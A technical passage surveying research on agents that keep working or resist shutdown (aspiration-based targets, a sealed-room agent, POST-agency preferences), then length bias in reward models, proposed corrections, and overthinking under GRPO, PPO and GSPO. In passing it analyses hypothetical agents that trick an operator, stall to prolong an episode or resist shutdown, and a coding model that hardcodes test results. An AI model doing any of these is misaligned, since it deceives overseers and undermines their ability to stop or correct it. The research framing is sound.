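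Aspiration-based designs give the agent a target to hit instead of a quantity to maximise. Suppose the target is a 0.95 chance of a full cauldron, and the agent has one plan with a 0.90 chance and another with a 0.99 chance. It can hit the target by choosing the better plan with probability 5/9 and the other plan otherwise. In a longer task, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected results it can reach from each state, and randomises between actions to keep the target within that range. More checking would overshoot the target, so doubt no longer gives the agent a reason to continue.

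However, an agent told to pour 100 litres on average could leave the cauldron empty half the time and pour 200 litres the other half. The designer needs further rules for choosing among plans that hit the target, such as a limit on how much the agent changes its surroundings. An exact target of 0.95 also makes the agent accept failures it could easily prevent, although a target range would let it do better. The method also needs an accurate model of what each action will do and a planner that uses it, and a language model normally provides neither in a form that engineers can inspect.

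### An agent in a sealed room

Another approach limits the period over which the agent maximises reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when someone opens the door or a time limit is reached. The agent maximises reward for the current episode only, and it cannot affect the outside world until that episode is over, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

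The agent also has to understand this. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer stores, and then try to trick the operator into getting somebody to change that number after the operator leaves the room. To make such beliefs unlikely, Cohen and colleagues penalise models of the world that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that an accurate model needs more memory if it includes outside events that affect the current rewards than if it treats the outside world as frozen. Under that assumption, they prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models for good approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe.

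The proof gives no date by which this happens. The agent would need far more computation than any real machine could supply, because it must consider a huge set of possible worlds that includes the true one. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the agent has an incentive to give a convincing answer, which will be correct only if the operator can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. They think people could safely fix this fault by trial and error.

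The agent may still have a reason to drag out its work inside the room. If the operator opens the door early, the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step, which creates a survival bias. The agent could earn more reward by keeping the operator in the room, perhaps by releasing a solution in instalments. The time limit caps the delay but doesn't remove the incentive.

### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

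A designer could instead accept that the agent may always have a reason to continue, and try to ensure that it lets people stop it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible course of events from the agent's start to its shutdown, and its length is measured in steps. Such an agent might prefer making ten paperclips in five steps to making nine in five steps. But it would have no preference between either of these and a six-step trajectory, however many paperclips the longer one produced.

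Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. He argues that the agent can still reliably choose between allowing shutdown and resisting it, rather than resisting some of the time by chance. His argument uses the same principle that keeps the broom pouring, which is that a competent agent never gives a real possibility a probability of zero. Allowing shutdown and resisting it can therefore lead to the same possible lengths of time before shutdown, only with different probabilities, so the agent can have a preference between them.

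His example concerns an agent that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a second step much more likely.

| Option | If shutdown comes after one step | If shutdown comes after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

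An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. The agent that Thornley proposes compares resisting shutdown with allowing it, separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives this agent one more paperclip at both lengths, so it doesn't resist.

The general proof assumes, among other things, that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, a customer with no preference between the ice-cream flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. Together with the preferences described above, this implies that the agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different lengths, a property Thornley calls neutrality. He also assumes that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. It follows that the agent never resists shutdown when some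 way of allowing it is at least as good for every length and better for at least one.

Thornley argues, but does not prove, that competent agents will meet these conditions and that resisting almost always has a drawback. He gives two kinds of exception. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its off switch because the site is convenient. It might also take its survival after resisting as evidence of its power, and so expect to make more paperclips. If the 2 in the table were 10, neither option would be better for both lengths, and neutrality would not settle the choice. He thinks such cases would cause little trouble in practice, partly because an agent would devote few resources to resisting.

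To train these preferences, developers would give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Thornley reports that he and his co-authors found that this works in simple reinforcement-learning agents. That result is limited evidence about large language models.

A neutral broom still keeps pouring for as long as it runs, because between two trajectories of the same length it prefers the one with the better chance of a full cauldron. But it won't give anything up to get more time. By the same reasoning, it won't give anything up to bring its own shutdown forward, so the decision to stop still has to come from a person, the surrounding program or a limit.

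### Whether trained systems pursue reward

The cauldron argument is about an agent that compares plans and chooses the best one. A trained neural network may not work like this, as the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In policy gradient methods, which are commonly used for training, the reward determines how strongly each update reinforces the computations that led to that reward. If engineers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever made the robot recognise the rubbish and pick it up. The robot can learn this without having any concept of reward or pursuing it.

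Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people often pursue other things. Selecting for high reward equally selects for anything that reliably accompanies it, such as reaching the goal. On this view, a broom trained to fill cauldrons might learn to pour until the water reaches a line and then stand still, with no estimate of success to push closer to 1.

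The writer gwern argues, in a reply to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some explicitly search for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and training without such a search can also produce a network that learns to plan internally. Turner limited his original essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. He has since become somewhat less confident about language models, because they learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He still expects that ordinary training won't by itself produce a system that chooses reward over completing the task.

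Behaviour alone rarely settles the dispute. A coding model that writes the expected test results directly into its program earns reward without solving the problem. It may be pursuing reward, or it may only have learned to make tests pass. Given the strength of Turner's objection, we should not infer from the form of a reward that a trained model will check its work forever or gather resources to do so. That prediction still applies to programs that maximise explicitly, such as a controller that orders another test whenever that would raise its estimate of success.

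A weaker conclusion holds even if Turner is right. If checking makes success more likely and carries no penalty, reinforcement learning tends to make checking more common, whatever the model pursues. But this pressure weakens quickly as the success rate approaches 1. Telling a success rate of 0.99 from one of 0.999 at two standard errors takes about 540 runs of each kind, while telling 0.999 from 0.9999 takes about 5,400. Training on the task in the table would therefore probably teach a model to check once or twice, not endlessly. The model might then carry the habit over to easy tasks where checking is useless, which is one possible source of repeated self-checking in reasoning models.

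The proof of neutrality also still holds despite the objection, because it depends on what an agent chooses, not why. The proof does require the agent's choices to be consistent, and only experiments can show whether a language model's choices are consistent enough.

The objection also doesn't fix the goal. The cauldron goal gives a utility of 1 to a full cauldron whether the floor is dry or flooded. If a broom trained on that score stops in time, it must have learned to do so from something else, such as human demonstrations or a penalty for each bucket.

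## Preference reward models that favour longer answers

Reward models often favour longer answers because they are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people choose the longer one slightly more often. A reward model can learn from these choices to treat length as a sign of quality, and reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards longer answers.

### How a small imbalance becomes a bias

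Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often always choosing the longer answer would pick the preferred one in three sets of comparisons. It would do so 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, where people compared long answers to open questions. The rate was 59.6% on Stack, which ranks answers from technical forums by upvotes, and 63.1% on RLCD, a set of dialogues with automatically generated preferences. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, report that the preferred answer was longer in 59.78% of pairs in part of OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations.

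The usual formula for turning score gaps into probabilities of preference is called Bradley–Terry. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂ with scores R, it is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / (exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A network given only the information of which answer was longer would fit the WebGPT data best by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.557 / 0.443), or about 0.23.

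The trained reward models relied on length much more than the imbalance alone would suggest. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each WebGPT prompt and found an average correlation of 0.72 between length and score, yet the same reward model agreed with people's choices on only 61.5% of unseen pairs. To find out why, they tracked the score gap for each training pair throughout training. Most gaps stayed near zero, which suggests that the model couldn't distinguish the better answer. Where the gap was large, people had usually preferred the longer answer, and when the model strongly favoured the wrong answer, that answer was usually the longer one. The model therefore seems to have learned mostly from a minority of easy pairs.

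Cai and colleagues replaced each prompt with an unrelated one, so that neither answer fitted the question. Their reward models still scored the same answer higher in more than 85% of pairs, and matched the original human preference about 60% of the time. Length may not explain all of this, because a careful answer can look careful even beside the wrong question. But the scores rose almost linearly with length, regardless of the prompt.

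### When another sentence pays

Once the KL penalty is counted, a language model that could end its answer does better to continue while

expected gain in score > β × expected increase in KL divergence.

In an invented example, each extra token raises the score by 0.005 and adds 0.1 to the divergence, and β is 0.04. The penalty per token is then 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004, so each extra token yields a net gain of 0.001. If each token raised the score by only 0.003, the model would do better to stop. Whether it has already answered the question matters only through the effect on the score.

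The divergence actually grows by different amounts at different tokens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reference model would stop at a certain point half the time, and the trained model stops there one time in twenty. This adds about 0.49 to the divergence, which gives a penalty of about 0.02. If the trained model then continues as the reference model would have, the divergence doesn't increase until the next likely stopping point. The trained model continues 45 percentage points more often, so if each token adds 0.005 to the reward, nine more tokens are enough to offset the penalty. The KL term can therefore do little to limit length even when it restrains strange wording.

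Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that would maximise this objective exactly:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability for the answer. With β = 0.04, if a longer answer scores 0.5 more than a shorter one, its odds relative to the shorter one grow by a factor of exp(0.5 / 0.04), or about 270,000. Tripling β to 0.12 cuts the factor to about 64. Real training ends long before it reaches this optimum, but the formula shows how a modest bonus for length can outweigh the reference model's tendency to stop.

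### The 2023 experiments

Singhal and colleagues tested how reward models that favour longer answers affect a language model. They trained Llama-7B, which is small and old by current standards, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with β set to 0.04.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
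| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, "A Long Way to Go" sorted answers into 20-token length groups and measured how much the reward model's score rose within each group. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The second figure is uncertain because the answers before and after training barely overlapped in length. In another run, with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.12, the lengths stayed closer together, and 15% of the score increase was not due to length.

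The length-only reward ignored content. It was 1 − |length / L − 1|, which peaks at a target length L, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. Training on it worked about as well as training on the learned reward. The win rates come from language models used in place of human judges, and these may favour long answers too. However, the length-only model's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from the model trained on the learned reward. They also did better than answers chosen by sampling eight from the starting model and keeping the longest, which averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time.

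So some of the extra tokens probably added content. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, which the starting model would rarely write, and so pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens but won only 53% of comparisons.

They also tried seven ways of controlling length, and none worked on all three datasets. Tripling β brought WebGPT answers down to 120 tokens, but these won only 45% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model. The same change made RLCD answers slightly longer. Subtracting a length penalty made training fail on WebGPT and Stack, and leaving long answers out of the updates made training fail on Stack and RLCD. Rescaling the scores cut WebGPT answers to 128 tokens with almost no loss of quality, but had little effect on Stack.

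Balancing the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones gave the most uneven results. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The method worked on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and beat the ordinary PPO model's answers 57% of the time.

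### Corrections and their assumptions

ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two output layers, or heads. One head is trained to produce a score that follows the answer's length, and the other to produce a score uncorrelated with length. Developers then discard the length head and use the other as the measure of quality. This method treats quality as unrelated to length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that it also relies on the Pearson correlation, which captures only straight-line trends. A score that rose with length up to 200 tokens and fell afterwards could have zero correlation with length and still reward a model for padding a short answer.

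*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a product-of-experts method, which trains a reward model with 7 billion parameters alongside one with 560 million and combines their outputs to predict people's choices. The small model has a higher learning rate and its input text is blurred by random noise, so it should learn only crude patterns. The large model then has less need to learn those patterns, and it alone supplies the reward during reinforcement learning. The method never measures length, and it works as intended only if the crude patterns are mostly length and contain little of value.

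Developers can also correct the scores of a finished reward model, which is called post-hoc calibration. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a regression to answers of similar length to estimate how the score changes with length, then subtract that trend. They assume the trend is bias and holds for every prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tried the method on five reward models with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

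In training, however, a language model's answer is compared with other answers to the same prompt. After the correction, the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers within prompts, and in three of them the correlation between length and reward was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers. A likely reason is that some prompts call for an essay and others for a date, so a trend fitted across all prompts need not hold among answers to any one of them.

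In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compare a reward model's internal activations on concise and wordy versions of the same correct solution, find the direction that separates the two, and remove it. This assumes that the network represents length mainly along one direction. On AlpacaEval, the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted quality of the highest-scoring answers improved for four of the five reward models. The researchers found this method better than calibration, but several of them also worked on the critical test of calibration, so an independent comparison would be useful.

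In response-conditioned modelling, Cai and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 words. The reward model must learn to score it higher under the original prompt than under the same prompt with a 150-word limit. If the rejected answer has 100 words, it meets the limit, so the model must score it higher with the limit than without. Each comparison uses the same answer twice, so favouring long text doesn't help the model choose correctly. Cai and colleagues hope that a model that recognises explicit length limits will rely less on length when the prompt sets none.

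Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a test set so that the preferred answer was longer in one version of each pair and shorter in the other. A corrected reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 60.9% for ODIN and 55.6% without correction. The correction needed both kinds of comparison, since accuracy was only 58.5% or 52.1% with just one of them.

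Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, allows the relationship between length and score to be nonlinear. A small network learns to predict the reward model's score from the number of tokens alone. The reward model then trains again on people's choices, while also reducing the correlation between its scores and those predictions. The fitted curve was almost straight below 100 tokens and flatter from 100 to 200, with no clear trend above 200. Training a language model on those scores would therefore encourage it to expand short answers, but would do little to encourage answers longer than 200 tokens. Like ODIN, FiMi-RM treats any part of the score that length can predict as bias.

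In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model agreed with people. The last two columns describe the answers that the reward model scored highest out of eight. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred those answers to a common reference, adjusted for length.

| 7B reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when they chose the shorter | Overall accuracy | Average tokens | Adjusted win rate |
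|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.1% | 58.7% | 70.8% | 170 | 70.3% |
| ODIN | 78.7% | 60.0% | 70.3% | 123 | 71.6% |
| FiMi-RM | 71.2% | 67.4% | 69.0% | 146 | 72.8% |

FiMi-RM comes closest to treating longer and shorter answers alike. It loses some overall accuracy, partly because people chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, which favours a model biased towards length. ODIN hardly changes the gap in accuracy between longer and shorter answers, but it picks the shortest answers, so which method removed more bias depends on the measure.

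### When a correction moves the bias

A language model trained with a corrected reward may learn another way to raise its score. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a recent reward model, and subtracted a penalty for each token. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

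Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Because hedges also add words, a length penalty may further train the language model to sound certain.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because a model trained on the corrected reward will write answers that differ from those in the test, and those answers depend partly on the model it started from. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that it worked. They recommend testing a correction by using the corrected reward to select new answers or train a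 model, starting from at least two different language models, and checking for bias towards confidence and flattery as well as length.

### Current reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models, four of them near the top of a standard ranking. For each maths problem, they compared an incorrect solution (184 words on average) with a correct one (171 words) and with a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased model should prefer the correct solution equally often in both versions. The oldest model, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the concise version but often chose the wordy one. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise incorrect solution to a wordy correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

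The newer models can still give longer answers higher scores on average. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which penalised the wordy solutions, had a correlation of 0.267 between length and score on a general test set, compared with 0.611 for the DeBERTa model. A model can penalise wordiness and still show a positive correlation, because longer answers in a general collection may also be better, so the correlation alone doesn't establish a bias. Training a language model with a reward model that penalises wordiness could also make it stop before it has explained enough.

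Ordinary training can still produce a bias towards longer answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between reward and answer length for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. The paper's own correction, the most effective of those it compared, reduced this only to 0.468.

The effect on language models can be large too. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), RLHF with standard GRPO doubled the average answer length of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a test of difficult user requests. Rescaling the reward to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178 tokens with comparable or better quality, so at least in that experiment, the model didn't need the extra thousand tokens to improve. With standard GRPO, answers also kept growing throughout training, far beyond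 the 200 tokens at which Zhao and colleagues' curve levelled off, so that plateau is not a general limit.

### Fuller answers and added text

A reward model is sometimes right to prefer a longer answer. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, which may need a long answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, which may need only a sentence or two. They argue that ODIN and balanced data suppress length in both cases and so lose accuracy. Their reward model has a length head, a quality head, and a third component that uses the prompt to set how much length counts.

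On WebGPT, this adaptive model agreed with people on 63.2% of pairs, compared with 62.2% for an uncorrected model, 59.1% with balanced data and 57.9% for ODIN. Training a language model on the balanced-data reward cut its average answer to 125 tokens, from 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred these shorter answers 25% of the time and those from a model trained on the uncorrected reward 45% of the time. Answers from a model trained on the adaptive reward averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the uncorrected reward, and won 37% of comparisons while losing 28%.

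Some of Bu and colleagues' evidence is less direct than it looks, because they sorted pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" by whether the chosen or the rejected answer was longer. When the longer answer was chosen, it may have won because it was correct. A method that stops favouring length will lose accuracy on those pairs even if nobody cared about length. Their comparison of whole models is better evidence, although it relies on an AI judge that may itself favour longer answers.

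The objection holds when the extra length adds a missing step, a useful example or a warning the reader needs. It is much weaker for text that follows a complete answer, such as a recap or an offer of more help. *BiasReducer* (2026) draws a related distinction between a preference for length regardless of quality and a preference for unnecessary detail or repetition. But unnecessary detail can also appear before the question has been answered.

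Most of these studies measured total length, or its correlation with the score, so they did not distinguish fuller answers from added text. Fein and colleagues came closer to separating the two by making a correct solution wordier without changing its result. Cai and colleagues rewrote answers at three lengths while keeping their meaning, and scores from the uncorrected reward models rose with length. Both experiments show how reward models treat wordiness, but the rewriting could have spread the extra words throughout the answer. None of these studies measured how the score changes when text is added after a complete answer.

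To measure that, researchers could cut each answer at the sentence that completes it, then score it alone, with a recap added, and with an unrelated passage added. A reward model that favours longer answers might raise the score for the recap but lower it for an unrelated passage, such as the web page that Baidu's model wrote after "So the answer is Yes." If so, a bias towards length would explain why a model repeats its conclusion, but not why it starts a new document.

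## Rewards for correct answers and the reasoning that follows the answer

Many reward models trained on people's choices favour longer responses, but a verifiable reward for correct answers gives no credit for length. Reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards still often keep working long after they could have answered correctly, which researchers call overthinking. Some of this extra work may occur because checking can improve accuracy, and some may come from the formulas that turn rewards into model updates.

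### A flat reward

With a discount factor γ of 1 and no KL penalty, a model that has written a correct answer gets the same reward whether it stops or keeps writing.

Training on a flat reward can still change how often a model runs on, if responses that run on are right more or less often than others. Tsilivis and colleagues analysed a case of this for STaR, a simple method that samples responses, trains the model on the correct ones and repeats. In their task with 50 numbers, responses that included written working were always right and one-token guesses were right half the time. Each round therefore doubles the odds that a response includes working. If a quarter of responses include it at the start, the share rises to 40%, then 57%, then 73%.

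The same reasoning applies to any two styles of response. If one style is right with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, each round multiplies the odds of the first by *a*/*b*. Suppose that responses ending cleanly are right 60% of the time and those that run on are right 50% of the time. The odds of a clean ending then grow 1.2-fold per round and about sixfold over ten rounds. If both styles are right equally often, the factor is 1 and training does not change how often responses run on.

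Rechecking is different because it can change the answer. Let *p* be the probability that the current answer is right, *r* the probability that a check repairs a wrong answer, and *b* the probability that it spoils a right one. One more check changes the expected reward by

(1 − p)r − pb.

With r = 0.2 and b = 0.01, a model that is 60% sure gains 0.08 − 0.006 = 0.074 by checking. If it is 99% sure, it loses about 0.008. The break-even point is r / (r + b), or about 95%, so the model should check below that level and stop above it.

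A model that judges its own certainty poorly can't follow such a rule and may learn the same habit for every question. GRPO probably biases that habit towards checking. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO makes no update, so the model learns only from questions it sometimes gets wrong, where checking is most useful.

The habit also exists before reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen it. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model DeepSeek used to train the reasoning model R1-Zero. The base model already broke off to check its work, and in one response it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected in this way more often, but its responses with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. This doesn't settle whether reflection helps, since harder questions probably prompt more of it.

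### Text after the final answer

The multiplication models learned to find the product but not to end the output, which directly shows a flat reward failing to teach a model to stop. The models used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design. Before reinforcement learning, Tsilivis and colleagues had trained them on 808,000 examples of four-digit multiplication, half with the working written out.

These models had never learned to stop, and the reward did not encourage it, because a response that ended after the product earned no more than one that ran to the cap.

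In the same paper's task with 50 numbers, the reward for a correct answer depended on the token immediately before the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. The reward therefore covered the ending as well as the answer, and a response that continued past the product would lose it unless it happened to end on the right value. However, those models had already learned to stop in pre-training. Tsilivis and colleagues describe the multiplication result as an anecdote about a few early versions of a small model, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

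In a blog post, Wu (2025) reported that the text after the answer shrank in a larger model. Wu trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B for 93 steps on about 12,000 maths questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer in a box and 0 for anything else. Wu counted the tokens after the box and called the total the verbose length.

Accuracy stopped improving before step 30, but the text after the boxed answer kept getting shorter. Most of that text came from a small share of extremely long responses, which became rarer as training went on. Responses with code tended to have more text after the answer, and the model also wrote less code over time.

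Rambling responses may have become rarer because they were wrong more often, in which case training on correctness would reduce them without any term for length. The scoring may have contributed too. If the scorer took the last boxed answer, a response that went on to invent and solve a second question would have lost its reward. GRPO's preference for short correct answers probably wasn't the cause, because it comes from dividing by the length of each response, and Wu instead gave every token in a small batch the same weight.

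Wu's result comes from one small model and a short run, but it counts against the idea that a flat reward, which is the same with or without extra text, by itself makes text after the answer grow. That text declined in Wu's model but persisted in the multiplication models. Both outcomes are possible under a flat reward because the result depends on the model's earlier tendencies and on which kinds of response tend to be right.

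### How GRPO treats length

GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in that response. Suppose four responses to a question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets a score, or advantage, of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73. Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) The table shows these advantages divided by the number of tokens for responses of different lengths.

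| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| Wrong | 500 | −0.58 | −1.15 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −0.58 | −0.29 |

The update penalises each token of the 2,000-token failure a quarter as much as each token of the 500-token failure. Suppose the two responses are identical for almost 500 tokens, and then one ends while the other continues with "Wait". The update pushes down the probability of ending four times as hard as the probability of "Wait", so the model is more likely to continue the next time it reaches such a point.

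Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and by standard deviation. In the example, every token of the right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and every token of a wrong one has −0.25. The software may still divide by a constant, such as the maximum length, because that scales all responses equally.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths questions with each version. Responses grew longer under both while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong responses, and its accuracy held up. Dr. GRPO also shortened responses in a similar comparison using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

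The experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of eight responses with one right answer, it multiplies the raw advantages by about 3, compared with 2 when half are right. This weighting could also affect length if the hardest questions draw the longest responses.

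GRPO's fault also appears in implementations of PPO. Liu and colleagues examined five public implementations for language models and found that all of them divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the step over from pre-training, where every block of text has the same length and the division is harmless.

For correct answers, the same division has the opposite effect and favours shorter responses. If two of four responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1. One that ends at 200 tokens gets a push of 5 thousandths per token, while one that continues to 800 tokens gets 1.25 thousandths. The decision to end at 200 is reinforced four times as strongly as the decision to go on. GRPO's length bias therefore can't explain by itself why a model keeps reasoning once it has the right answer.

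A reward for correct answers might indirectly encourage a model to keep reasoning after it has answered. When the model writes a candidate answer, it has no access to the checker's verdict. If training on failed questions teaches it to continue after a candidate answer, it may also continue when the candidate is right. The experiments with Dr. GRPO are compatible with this, but their clearest effect was on wrong responses, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure the text after a correct answer.

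### Negative rewards under PPO

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi et al., 2025) traced long responses to a related effect in PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, then uses the gap between the prediction and the result to assign credit or blame to the tokens. A setting called λ can make that credit or blame shrink by a constant factor with each step back from the end of the response.

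As a simplified example, suppose that the predicted reward is always 0, a failed response earns −1, and λ is 0.95. The last token then gets a blame of 1, the one before it 0.95, the next about 0.90, and so on. The total is about 20 for any long response, so the average per token is 0.04 in a failed response of 500 tokens and 0.01 in one of 2,000. With λ = 1, every token gets a blame of 1, so the average is the same at any length.

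The same happens with rewards of 0 and 1, because a reward of 0 is lower than predicted, and so acts as a penalty, whenever the second network predicted some chance of success. On this account, responses will gradually get longer if the model fails most of its training questions and shorter if it solves most of them. Fatemi and colleagues report that they shortened a model's reasoning without lowering its accuracy by adding a second phase of training on a few questions it could sometimes solve.

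That experiment supports the account, though other explanations would predict the same result. For example, when a model can already solve a question, its shorter attempts may be correct more often, and rewarding correctness would then favour them under any algorithm. Like GRPO's bias, the account explains why failed responses grow but predicts shorter responses after success, so it does not explain why reasoning continues after a correct answer.

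### Why GSPO shortens responses

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a successor to GRPO that trains some large models more stably, but its division by length can shorten responses so much that accuracy suffers. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with both algorithms under otherwise identical settings. Responses grew longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO.

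The proposed explanation starts with clipping, a safeguard in both GRPO and GSPO that ignores part of an update once the model has moved too far from the version that produced the responses. GRPO ignores single tokens, whereas GSPO ignores whole responses, and with commonly used settings it ignores more wrong responses than right ones.

In the group of four above, the right answer's advantage of 1.73 balances the advantages of the three wrong answers, which add up to −1.73. If clipping removes one of the wrong answers, the other two add up to only −1.15. Right answers then outweigh wrong ones in the update, and dividing by length favours shorter right answers.

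To remove the bias, the researchers multiply each response's contribution by its length. Compared with GSPO, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, by up to 2.9% for one text model and 6.9% for another. GSPO had therefore probably trained away some reasoning that the models needed. However, the researchers made this comparison to test their own correction, and they regard longer responses as a sign of better reasoning.

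Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the length bias in GRPO "not very significant", because right and wrong answers roughly balance in each update. This fits poorly with the results for Dr. GRPO. Even with that balance, the update would still shorten right answers and lengthen wrong ones, so the bias remains. These changes could offset each other and leave the average length about the same, so a plot of average length alone can hide the effect.

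The choice of training questions also affects response length. When the same researchers trained with GSPO on ViRL39K, a mixed set of questions about images, responses got shorter. Adding a set of harder maths problems made them longer, although the algorithm and its bias hadn't changed. An increase in response length during training is therefore weak evidence for any one of these causes.

### Cutting a reasoning trace short

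Researchers can measure overthinking by cutting a model's reasoning short and making it answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) let a model finish reasoning, then split the reasoning into steps at line breaks. They made a shortened version ending after each step, and one with no reasoning. To each version they added a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer" and the opening of an answer box, which forced the model to answer immediately. The earliest cut that produces the correct answer marks where the reasoning became sufficient.

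They call the reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the final answer is still right, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong. The table gives their results for two text models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| | Qwen3, GPQA | Qwen3, AIME | InternS1, GPQA | InternS1, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no reasoning | 37.0% | 25.0% | 37.3% | 11.1% |
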